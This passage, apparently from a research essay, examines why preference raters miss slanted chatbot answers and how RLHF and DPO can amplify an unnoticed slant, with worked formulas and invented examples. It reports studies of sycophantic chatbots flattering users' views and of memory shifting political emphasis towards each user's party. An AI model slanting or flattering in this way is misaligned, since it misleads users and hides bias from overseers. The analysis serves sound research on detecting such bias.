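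A more charitable explanation may be that people assume whoever drew the diagram included everything important, much as a rater may assume that a chatbot would mention the main arguments. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested this idea by varying how credible the diagram's cover story was, and also tested whether people were unsure which causes belonged under which branch. It identifies reliance on what readily comes to mind as the broad threat to such estimates, with confusion about the categories adding to it in some cases.

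In the fault-tree experiments, people also judged a cause to be more important when the researchers split its branch into two, though the diagram covered the same problems as before. The slanted rent-control answer similarly states that rent control can leave fewer flats for people still looking, and two sentences later that newcomers "can be shut out". These are largely the same point, and a reader could easily count it twice.

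### Why silence arouses so little suspicion

In principle, a reader could treat silence as evidence. Economists have a well-known argument for why this should work. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, on a scale from 1 to 5, and can either prove it or keep quiet. Sellers with a 5 will prove it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, so sellers with a 4 want to prove theirs, and so on down the scale. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by speaking, so buyers correctly assume that a silent seller has a 1.

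In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which one player held private information and another had to act on it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about the silence, at least without repeated feedback.

Those players knew that the other player might have a reason to hide something, but raters usually have no such cue. A chatbot's answer on rent control reads like a summary, and the rater has no obvious reason to ask why it doesn't include more arguments in tenants' favor.

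Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher came closer to that situation in *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), because they didn't tell participants that anything was missing. They had 1,261 Americans read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. The full article contained three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Most participants got a shorter version with the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

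Readers of the half-articles considered their information as adequate as readers of the full article did, and felt as competent to decide. They were also more confident that their recommendation was the best (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale). Yet the missing half strongly affected what people recommended. About 88% of those who read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read the full article and about 23% of those who read only the case against.

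Gehlbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that this result is obvious, since participants had no way of knowing about the arguments they hadn't seen. That makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't make raters more reliable, because a rater who has never read about rent control also has no way of knowing which arguments a response leaves out.

An answer can also be slanted by giving a weak case for one side, which may be more effective than ignoring that side completely. In four experiments on two-sided disputes, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that hearing a weak case for one side often made people more confident that the other side was right. The slanted rent-control answer includes such a case in its one sentence on what supporters claim. A hurried rater who checks whether both sides appear will find that they do, and if the rater assumes that sentence is the best supporters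 can offer, rent control will sound like a poor idea.

### When the second answer shows what is missing

Preference raters see two answers, which gives them a big advantage over most of these participants. In a mixed pair, the rater doesn't have to know the missing argument in advance, because the balanced answer states it.

Gehlbach and colleagues had half of the people who read a one-sided article go on to read the remaining arguments. About a third of them changed their recommendation, and the two one-sided groups, taken together, then gave recommendations in line with those of people who had read everything from the start. The researchers had expected people who started with one side to stick with their first impressions. People may be less flexible about real political issues than about a fictional school, but the result suggests that missing arguments can still have their usual effect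 when people read them later.

Comparing the two answers helps, but the rater still has to spot the difference and recognise it as a flaw in one answer, not a bonus in the other. The slanted answer also makes points that the balanced one lacks, about well-off tenants and about allowing more building. A rater who tallies what each answer adds might reasonably rate them equal.

Comparing two answers doesn't help a rater notice an argument that both omit. For example, neither rent-control answer mentions paying poor tenants a housing allowance, which some people would consider the main alternative. A rater who didn't already have housing allowances in mind probably wouldn't notice they were missing. Even a rater who did notice couldn't record the omission by preferring one answer, since both share it.

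How often this happens depends on how consistently the model leaves an argument out. Suppose a model writes two answers to the same question independently, with a fixed chance of including a given argument in each:

| Chance that an answer includes the argument | Both include it | Only one includes it | Neither includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |

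Comparing two answers helps raters most when the model omits the argument half the time. If the model includes it in only one answer in 20, nine pairs out of ten don't include it at all. So comparison is least useful for detecting the most consistent slant, which developers should most want to find. Larger sets of answers help somewhat. With nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's raters ranked at once, at least one would include the argument 37% of the time, compared with about 10% for a pair.

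### What makes people better at it

A single question can reduce selection neglect. In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues again gave students one side of each dispute. Before half of the students made a prediction, the researchers asked them whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7.

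The students who answered that question rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. Without the question, students seem to have given the other side little thought rather than judged it weak.

Enke had similar success with a single line on the screen reminding participants to pay attention to the balls they couldn't see. On a scale from 0 (fully correcting for the hidden numbers) to 1 (ignoring them completely), average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median fell from 0.50 to 0.10.

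Expertise also helps somewhat. The mechanics' results suggest that it doesn't help at all, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later fault-tree study, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased. Even they did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

Paying participants for accuracy did not eliminate neglect of the hidden numbers in Enke's experiment. They could earn up to €18 for an accurate guess, and those with hidden numbers stood to earn about €4 less on average than the comparison group. Enke didn't vary the stakes, so a larger reward might have helped. Participants who took longer did slightly better, but even if the extra time caused the improvement, going from complete neglect to a correct answer would take about four more minutes per task, and the average participant spent 48 seconds.

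The evidence is mixed on whether feedback helps people notice what is missing. Enke gave some participants six practice tasks and told them the right answer after each, but they showed no sign of improvement. Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism specifically where players did not get repeated feedback. Perhaps people need many rounds of feedback, or need to see what the other side was hiding. Raters are unlikely to get either, because they don't usually find out later that they overlooked an argument.

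### Would raters behave the same way?

These results may not apply to rating work. Brenner's students predicted votes and Enke's participants estimated averages, so neither group had to judge the quality of a text. People can also be swayed by a one-sided answer even when they notice that it is one-sided.

Raters also have knowledge and opinions about real political topics, which Gehlbach's participants couldn't have had about a fictional school. Someone who has campaigned for rent control will immediately notice that the slanted answer underrepresents the tenants' side.

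Other differences suggest that raters would do worse than Enke's participants, who knew that numbers were missing, how many there were and how the computer had chosen them. A rater knows none of this about an answer. Anyone could infer the drugstore's arguments from the background, but the best arguments in a policy dispute may depend on research the rater has never seen. Enke's result on awkward numbers also suggests that a long checklist and a three-minute limit would further reduce raters' accuracy.

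Selection neglect probably carries over to arguments that both answers omit, because the rater then has no more information than the study participants did. The laboratory evidence is much weaker for pairs in which only one answer omits an argument, since none of these studies asked people to choose between a one-sided text and a complete one.

Brenner's question would be easy to add to a rating form. Before choosing an answer, the rater could write down the best argument for each side and check whether each answer includes both. Brenner and colleagues thought that having people list specific arguments might reduce the bias more than their simple question did, but they didn't test this.

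Such a prompt can only help raters recall what they already know. It worked for Enke's participants because most could work out the hidden numbers as soon as they thought about them. A rater who has never heard that rent control helps people stay in their homes may have nothing to write in the blank box. That rater needs a list of the main arguments, and someone has to decide which arguments to include.

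## Does a slant that matches the rater's own views pass as neutral?

The slanted rent-control answer would annoy a tenants' campaigner, but someone who opposes rent control might find it a fair summary. Psychologists have studied this kind of disagreement since the 1980s, mostly with news coverage, and have found that people notice slant against their own side more readily than slant in its favour. The evidence on chatbots is more limited but mostly consistent with this finding.

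### The hostile media effect

In 1982, Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces had moved into that part of the city. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same six American television news segments, 36 minutes in total, about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Of these students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

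| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias rating | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel judged favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel judged unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Both groups of partisans thought the coverage was biased against them, which is called the hostile media effect. Vallone and colleagues found two reasons for it.

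Opposing partisans can both see the same coverage as biased for two reasons. First, they judge it against what they believe to be the truth. As Lee Ross later told the Washington Post, if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will think someone who calls it grey is biased. Second, they seem to perceive or remember different coverage. In the study by Vallone and colleagues, the two sides disagreed about whether most references to Israel were positive or negative. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for these differences in perceived content, the two sides still gave very different bias ratings, so both mechanisms seem to matter.

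A rater who thinks the case against rent control is overwhelming could therefore notice and understand every argument in the balanced answer and still mark it down for being too favorable to rent control. If the evidence really is one-sided, the rater is applying the evidence standard and rejecting false balance. But raters who support rent control will be just as sure that the evidence favors their view.

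The effect doesn't always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues surveyed 160 voters by telephone. Two-thirds thought the media had been fair, but of those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, supporters of both main candidates rated specific articles and showed no general tendency to see them as biased against their side. Few of them felt strongly about either candidate. Many preference raters probably feel no more strongly about rent control than these people did about the candidates, so the Beirut result is best read as evidence about people who care a lot.

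Within both partisan groups, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. Vallone and colleagues suggest this was because these students could compare the coverage with arguments it might have included. Knowledgeable students also tended to be more emotionally involved, which makes the two factors hard to separate, but knowledge predicted perceived bias better than emotional involvement did. This is awkward for developers because the raters best able to spot a missing argument may also be the most likely to object to a balanced answer.

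The Beirut study can't show what happens when a text clearly favours one side, since nobody established how slanted the coverage was. *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* covers that case with three online experiments on opinionated cable news. Overall, people saw more bias in opinionated programmes than in ordinary ones. But people who agreed with a programme saw less bias in it than neutral viewers did, and much less than opponents did. Researchers call this the relative hostile media effect, and it can occur even when both sides agree on which way a text leans.

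### Agreeable chatbots

People also seem to see a chatbot as neutral when it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Some participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot that validated their views, and others to a disagreeable one that challenged them. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to use them more.

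The people who called the disagreeable chatbot biased had reason to, since the researchers had set it up to argue against them, but they overlooked the agreeable one's bias. PsyPost reports a similar result from research on personal advice, in which people often described flattering chatbots as fair and honest.

But Rathje and colleagues compared chatbots that agreed with people to chatbots that disagreed. A preference rater with a mixed pair chooses between a slanted answer and a balanced one, and a balanced answer is much less irritating than a chatbot that argues with you. They also found that one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. A subtly slanted answer need not validate the rater, and without validation it might lose much of its appeal, even if it still passed as neutral.

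The large survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall is more reassuring. Many Democrats agreed with Republicans that the chatbots' answers leaned left, and the two parties differed mainly over how far. In the later run that Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats still saw a left lean in three of the five models whose results he breaks down by party. This looks like a fairly mild case of the relative version of the hostile media effect. Under the full version, Democrats would have complained that chatbots lean right.

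In Hall's results, respondents from both parties preferred unslanted answers, which seems to contradict the preference for agreeable chatbots. The way slant was defined may partly explain this. If respondents' own judgments decided which answers counted as unslanted, a Democrat who liked a slightly left-leaning answer and thought it was neutral would be recorded as preferring neutrality. People can sincerely prefer neutral answers and still reward slant towards their own side if they mistake that slant for neutrality.

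Perceptions of bias also depend on what people have heard about the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4.1 tried to talk each participant out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as a belief in the benefits of rent control. Among participants who received no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, which made both Republicans and Democrats more likely to see a bias against their own.

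The strongest version of that warning reduced the change in people's beliefs by 28%, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Participants who got it wrote more and argued more. A warning that mentioned bias without naming a side had a weaker effect. This may help to explain why the warnings in the autocomplete experiment had so little effect, since people may guard against an opponent but not against bias in general. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't tell anyone that the chatbot favoured their own party, so it's unclear whether a warning can make people guard against a slant towards their own side.

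### Agreeing with the user or with oneself

So far the reader and the user have been the same person. In preference training, the reader is a rater, who is often not the user and might favour an answer because it suits either the user or the rater.

The best-known evidence comes from the early years of chatbots. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how much each feature contributes to a choice when the others stay the same:

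P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature than answer B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight in the regression, and σ converts the total into a probability.

Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the rater chose, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Between two otherwise equal answers, that would shift the odds from 50–50 to about 56–44 at most. Raters also favoured truthful answers. Together, all 23 features predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data, so they seem to capture most of what a reward model could learn from that data.

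A six-point effect is hardly noticeable in one comparison, but a reward model can easily learn one this consistent. The result calls for some caution because GPT-4 decided which answers matched the user's beliefs, and it may have missed the subtler cases. The data are also old, and current guidelines may discourage raters from rewarding agreement.

The result also can't show whether the raters were favouring the user's views or their own, because the crowd workers wrote the questions and then judged the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical analysis of preference training, separates the two explanations. A rater may choose the answer that feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even if the rater thinks the user is wrong. Or a rater may choose the answer that matches the rater's own belief, which will please the user only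 if the two agree.

These two habits lead to different kinds of slant. Suppose the rater opposes rent control and has to choose between an answer slanted in favour of it and one slanted against it:

| Who asks the question | Rater favours the user's view | Rater favours their own view |
|---|---|---|
| A supporter of rent control | Chooses the answer in favour | Chooses the answer against |
| An opponent of rent control | Chooses the answer against | Chooses the answer against |
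| Someone with no stated view | No consistent choice | Chooses the answer against |

Raters who favour answers that agree with the user reward a model for telling each side what it wants to hear, while raters who favour their own views reward the same slant whoever is asking. Only the second preference affects how raters judge answers to a plainly worded question like "Should our city adopt rent control?", because the user hasn't stated a view.

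Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because the rater then shares the user's beliefs. They did not test this, but a developer could by giving the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the questions and to other raters whose politics it knows. Independent raters should reduce this kind of sycophancy, but their own politics can still affect their ratings. If most of them lean the same way, the model would learn their lean instead of the user's.

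### When the slant follows the user

A model can adjust its politics to a user even when the prompt states no opinion. Chatbots now remember earlier conversations, and *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes a test of how this memory affects political answers. The project's Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the four days before the November 2026 midterms.

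A browser extension put the same questions through each participant's own ChatGPT account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers used the repeats to measure how much the slant varied by chance. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

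With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much the slant scores typically vary). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random personalised answer would lean further towards the user's party than a random unpersonalised one about 53% of the time, against 50% if memory made no difference. This average shift is too small for anyone to detect from a single answer.

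Some individual answers differed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone and attribute the slant mostly to what the answers emphasised.

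A shift towards the user's party can also make an answer less slanted. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. If ChatGPT's answers lean left without memory, then memory could make its answers to Republicans more balanced and its answers to Democrats less balanced.

These figures are preliminary and come from AI judges, not users. Judging from the other studies, readers are probably less likely to object to a personalised slant than to any other kind, though the audit did not measure this. A personalised slant favours the reader's own side, and people tend to see such a slant as neutral. It also works through emphasis, so there is no false claim to check. And users normally see only their own answers, so a Democrat in Michigan has no reason to suspect that a Republican neighbour gets a different one.

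Preference raters might not catch this slant either. An outside rater who doesn't know the user's politics can't tell that an answer has shifted towards the user's views. If users rate their own conversations, they are judging a slant that matches what they already believe.

### Would a politically mixed panel help?

An obvious remedy is to recruit raters from both sides and let their biases cancel out. This can work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of rent control's supporters prefer an answer slanted in its favour to a balanced answer, but only 20% of its opponents do. Suppose also that opponents are just as fond of an answer slanted their way. Each slanted answer then gets this share of the votes against the balanced one:

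| Panel | Answer slanted for rent control | Answer slanted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Half supporters, half opponents | 40% | 40% |
| 65% supporters | 46% | 34% |
| 80% supporters | 52% | 28% |

The balanced answer wins on an evenly split panel, even though most people on each side prefer their own side's slant. It keeps winning until one side makes up three-quarters of the panel. So a developer might only need enough raters from each side to keep the other side's slant from winning, rather than an exact political balance.

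The two sides' biases may not be this symmetrical. If one side's raters care or know more about the topic, they will penalise hostile slant more often, and an evenly split panel will still lean towards them. Rater pools may also be less balanced than developers realise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites earlier research showing that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, university-educated and younger people.

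A bigger problem is a slant that both sides miss. Suppose a new answer on rent control mentions housing allowances, which the earlier two leave out. Raters on both sides have never considered the idea, and 55% of each group prefer a shorter answer without it. The shorter answer then gets 55% of the votes whatever the panel's political mix. Hiring more raters from both parties would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. Raters on a national panel may share many assumptions like this, because party politics determines which options people hear about.

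Raters can also share a bias that has nothing to do with their opinions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for stress or distress that builds up during rating work. It argues that a reward model learns the average of raters' judgements across the states they were in while rating. Random variation mostly cancels out. But if strain is common and strained raters consistently favour a certain kind of answer, more data won't remove that tendency, even if raters work independently.

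The audit tests mainly for unusually strong emotional validation in a model's answers, not for missing arguments, and its central idea is still a hypothesis. But tiredness could plausibly affect how raters judge slant too. Late in a long shift, Democratic and Republican raters may both stop considering what an answer leaves out.

### What pooled votes hide

Even when raters on the two sides disagree, the developer may never find out. If every supporter of rent control chooses one answer and every opponent chooses the other, an evenly split panel produces a 50–50 result, the same as a panel that can't tell the answers apart. A reward model trained only on the pooled votes will give both answers the same score in either case. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis note in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) that both RLHF and DPO often assume that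 all raters have the same preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything missing from the data, such as the rater's politics. They proved that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the alternatives. With two answers, this amounts to a majority vote.

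Borda counts record how many people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which is an unintended slant by omission.

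Suppose 80% of the chatbot's student users are well off and gain 1 point of benefit each when it leaves out the grants, while the other 20% are poorer and gain 10 points each when it includes them. Per 100 users, leaving out the grants produces 80 points and including them produces 200, but leaving them out wins the vote by 80 to 20. The poorer students know what is missing but are outvoted, and the pooled data don't show that they were a group with something in common.

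Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that divides raters would get a wide range, and a developer could then favour answers that do reasonably well even at the bottom of their range. In their tests, the method detected a conflict between raters judging helpfulness and raters judging harmlessness, without being told which were which. They did not test it on political disagreement. The method also depends on raters disagreeing, so an answer with an omission that nobody notices would get a narrow range and look safe.

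### Requiring approval from both sides

A more direct approach is to record who each rater is. Two public preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, include information about their raters. With this information, a developer can check whether support for an answer comes from all groups or only one. Without it, the developer can't tell whether a 60% vote for the slanted rent-control answer reflects mild approval across groups or a split between raters who loved the answer and raters who were angered by it.

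The developer still needs a rule for combining the groups' preferences. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for models that are Pareto-optimal, meaning no change could please one group more without pleasing another less. This stops a majority from making a minority worse off for no benefit. But it doesn't guarantee balance. If supporters of rent control prefer an answer slanted in its favour to any other, then every other answer would please them less, so the slanted answer is Pareto-optimal.

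A stricter rule would reward an answer only if both sides approve of it, no matter how many raters each side has. The social network X uses this kind of rule for Community Notes, the corrections users attach to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful.

Raters would need to say whether each answer is acceptable, not which one they like best. In the invented panel above, 80% of rent control's opponents but only 40% of its supporters prefer the balanced answer to the one slanted for rent control. If an answer had to win a majority on both sides, neither would pass. Even if raters judged acceptability, the Beirut study suggests that strong partisans might reject every fair answer on the topics they care about most. The rule could also favour bland, noncommittal answers, since these give neither side much to object to.

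Partisans' knowledge may be more useful than their ratings. A developer could ask a supporter and an opponent of rent control to each name the best argument for their side that an answer leaves out, then have someone else check whether it belongs there. This would use what partisans know without letting them decide what counts as balanced. It would still miss an omitted alternative, such as housing allowances, if neither of them had thought of it.

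## What does preference training do with a slant that raters miss?

When raters don't notice a slant, preference training leaves it alone only if slanted answers win almost exactly half of their comparisons with balanced ones. If they win a bit more often for some other reason, such as being easier to read, training makes slant more common, and strong training can make it the norm. Two formulas give the size of the effect.

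### From votes to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and an answer two points ahead about 88%.

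Training a reward model means working backwards from the votes to the scores. If raters choose A over B with probability p, and there are enough votes to measure p accurately, the fitted scores differ by

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 60% win rate gives ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

If the slanted rent-control answer wins 60% of the time because raters find it clearer, its score ends up 0.405 points above the balanced answer's, the same lead it would have if raters had been voting for the slant. The reward gap for a question is the average score of its slanted answers minus the average score of its balanced ones.

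### From scores to a trained model

If training on these scores works perfectly, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, the result has an exact formula:

trained(y) = base(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

Here base(y) is the probability that the model would have written answer y before preference training, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation pressure, β, is how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. At β = 0 nothing changes. Many papers instead use β for the strength of the penalty, so their β is 1 divided by this one. DPO aims for the same result.

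Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this means when there are only two possible answers. Applied to slanted and balanced answers, with slanted ones winning a share w of mixed pairs, their result is

odds of slant after training = odds before training × (w / (1 − w))^β

where the odds are the slanted share divided by the balanced share.

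Because β is an exponent, training can turn a modest majority among raters into a near-certainty in the model's answers. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose penalties equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer one of them. At β = 10, the trained model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

### Four cases

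The numbers in these cases are invented. In (a) to (c), the model slants 30% of its answers to some question before preference training.

In case (a), raters don't notice the slant and have no other reason to prefer either kind of answer, so slanted answers win half of the mixed pairs. Training then multiplies the odds of a slanted answer by 1, and the slanted share stays at 30% however strong the pressure, even though training never rewards the slant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the broader point that harmful biases from internet text can persist through preference training.

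Raters who miss a slant may rarely be truly indifferent between answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour text to which the base model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. If the slanted description of rent control is also the familiar one, raters could prefer it without having any view on rent control.

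In case (b), raters still miss the slant, but slanted answers win 60% of mixed pairs because they read as clearer. The odds of a slanted answer start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At β = 1 they rise by a factor of 1.5, which takes the slanted share from 30% to 39%. At β = 5 they rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the share reaches 76%. At β = 10 the share is 96%.

Case (c) takes up the earlier example in which only some raters notice the slant. Here a share d notices it and still picks the slanted answer 10% of the time, while the rest behave as in case (b). The slanted answer's win rate is then

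w = 0.6(1 − d) + 0.1d = 0.6 − 0.5d

The reward model sees only this pooled rate, for the reasons that Siththaranjan and colleagues give. Slanted answers make up the following share after training:

| Raters who notice | Win rate | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 10% | 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |

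The break-even point is 20% of raters noticing the slant. At β = 5, if 30% notice instead of 10%, the slanted share falls from 54% to 14%. This is a reason to improve detection even if most raters will never be good at it. But the break-even point depends on how much clearer the slanted answers seem. If they won 70% of the votes from raters who missed the slant, the break-even point would be a third of raters.

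In case (d), suppose that 20% of the model's answers are openly slanted, 20% are subtly slanted and 60% are balanced. Raters penalize only open slant, so openly slanted answers score −2 and lose to balanced answers, which score 0, about 88% of the time. Subtly slanted answers score +0.405 for their clarity.

| Kind of answer | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly slanted | 20% | 3% | almost 0% |
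| Subtly slanted | 20% | 32% | 72% |
| Balanced | 60% | 65% | 28% |

At β = 1, open slant has almost gone and balanced answers are more common than before, which would probably please a developer. But subtle slant has grown by more than half, and an audit that looks only for declared opinions wouldn't find it. With more optimization pressure, subtle slant displaces the balanced answers too.

### When a trait grows and when it shrinks

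These cases are examples of a general result that Shapira and colleagues prove. Let g(y) measure any trait of an answer, such as its length, or let it be 1 for a slanted answer and 0 for a balanced one. Then

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Shapira and colleagues calculate the covariance over the answers the model would have written before training. It is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to have higher values of e^(βr), so a trait grows if high-scoring answers tend to have more of it than average. The theorem holds for any trait with a limited range. They apply it to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, but it also covers slant.

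For a yes-or-no trait the formula becomes simpler. If a share q of the answers has the trait before training, its share changes by

q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers with the trait and m₀ is the average among the rest. For case (b) at β = 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points, which matches the rise from 30% to 39%. The q(1 − q) factor means that training on these scores can't amplify a slant the model never shows, and has little to work with if the slant is very rare.

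Under weak pressure, slant grows if slanted answers score higher on average than balanced ones, and shrinks if they score lower. Under strong pressure this rule can fail, because e^(βr) gives far more weight to the highest scores. In case (d), the two kinds of slanted answer have an average score of about −0.8, well below the balanced answers' 0, and at β = 1 slanted answers as a whole fall from 40% to 35%. But once β passes about 1.7, they become more common than they were before training, because the subtle ones have the highest scores of all.

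The overall win rate can also mislead, because the reward gap depends on the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over mixed pairs, where p is the slanted answer's chance of winning. A few lopsided losses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten slanted answers are subtle and win 60% of the time, while the tenth is blatant and wins 1% of the time. Slanted answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, yet the reward gap is slightly negative. A developer who wants to know what training will do to subtle slant has to measure the win rate of subtly slanted answers separately.

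Shapira and colleagues also analyse best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, however small its lead. If every slanted answer scores even slightly higher than every balanced one, best-of-4 returns a balanced answer only when all four are balanced. If 30% of answers are slanted before selection, the slanted share after it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

They tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with three small public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As N rose, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

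The reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts, and whether training amplifies the bad habit depends on the question. The 30–40% figure may also be partly about tone, because Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, and one set may simply have sounded more encouraging. It would be a mistake to apply the figure to political slant, where there is often no factual error for a reward model to penalise. (Direct measurements of slant in reward models are a separate matter, although *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links some of their other biases to patterns in the training data.)

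### How far to trust the numbers

All four cases assume that developers have unlimited votes, that the reward model fits those votes perfectly, and that training reaches the exact solution. Real training at best approximates these conditions, so 76% is not a forecast.

An experiment with a planted bias gives a rough idea of how much pressure real training applies. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) had simulated raters compare answers signed with different first names. When two answers differed only in the racial association of the name, the answer with the favoured name won about 67% of the time. DPO raised the favoured names' share of a small model's signatures from 52% to 99%, which corresponds to a β between 6 and 7 in the two-answer formula. So β = 5 is plausible, although a model can learn a name at the end of an answer much more easily than a pattern of omissions.

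A less obvious assumption matters more. Case (b) gives every slanted answer the same lead in clarity, as if a balanced answer could never be equally clear. Suppose instead that 80% of slanted answers and 50% of balanced ones are clear. Raters choose the clearer answer five times out of six and toss a coin if there is no difference. Slanted answers still win exactly 60% of mixed pairs, but the effect of training is very different:

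| | β = 1 | β = 5 | Most it can ever reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every slanted answer has the same lead | 39% | 76% | 100% |
| Some balanced answers are just as clear | 38% | 41% | 41% |

In the second row, training pushes the model towards clear answers. Before training, 24% of all answers are clear and slanted and 35% are clear and balanced, so the slanted share levels off at 24/59, or 41%.

Which row is closer to the truth depends on why slanted answers read well. If they happen to have shorter sentences, training can teach the model to write balanced answers with shorter sentences. But leaving out the other side also makes an answer easier to follow, because the reader has fewer complications to keep track of, and a balanced answer can't gain that advantage without becoming slanted. The published experiments don't establish the reason, but a developer could find out by having editors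 tidy up the balanced answers and checking whether raters still prefer the slanted ones.

### Don't rater errors average out?

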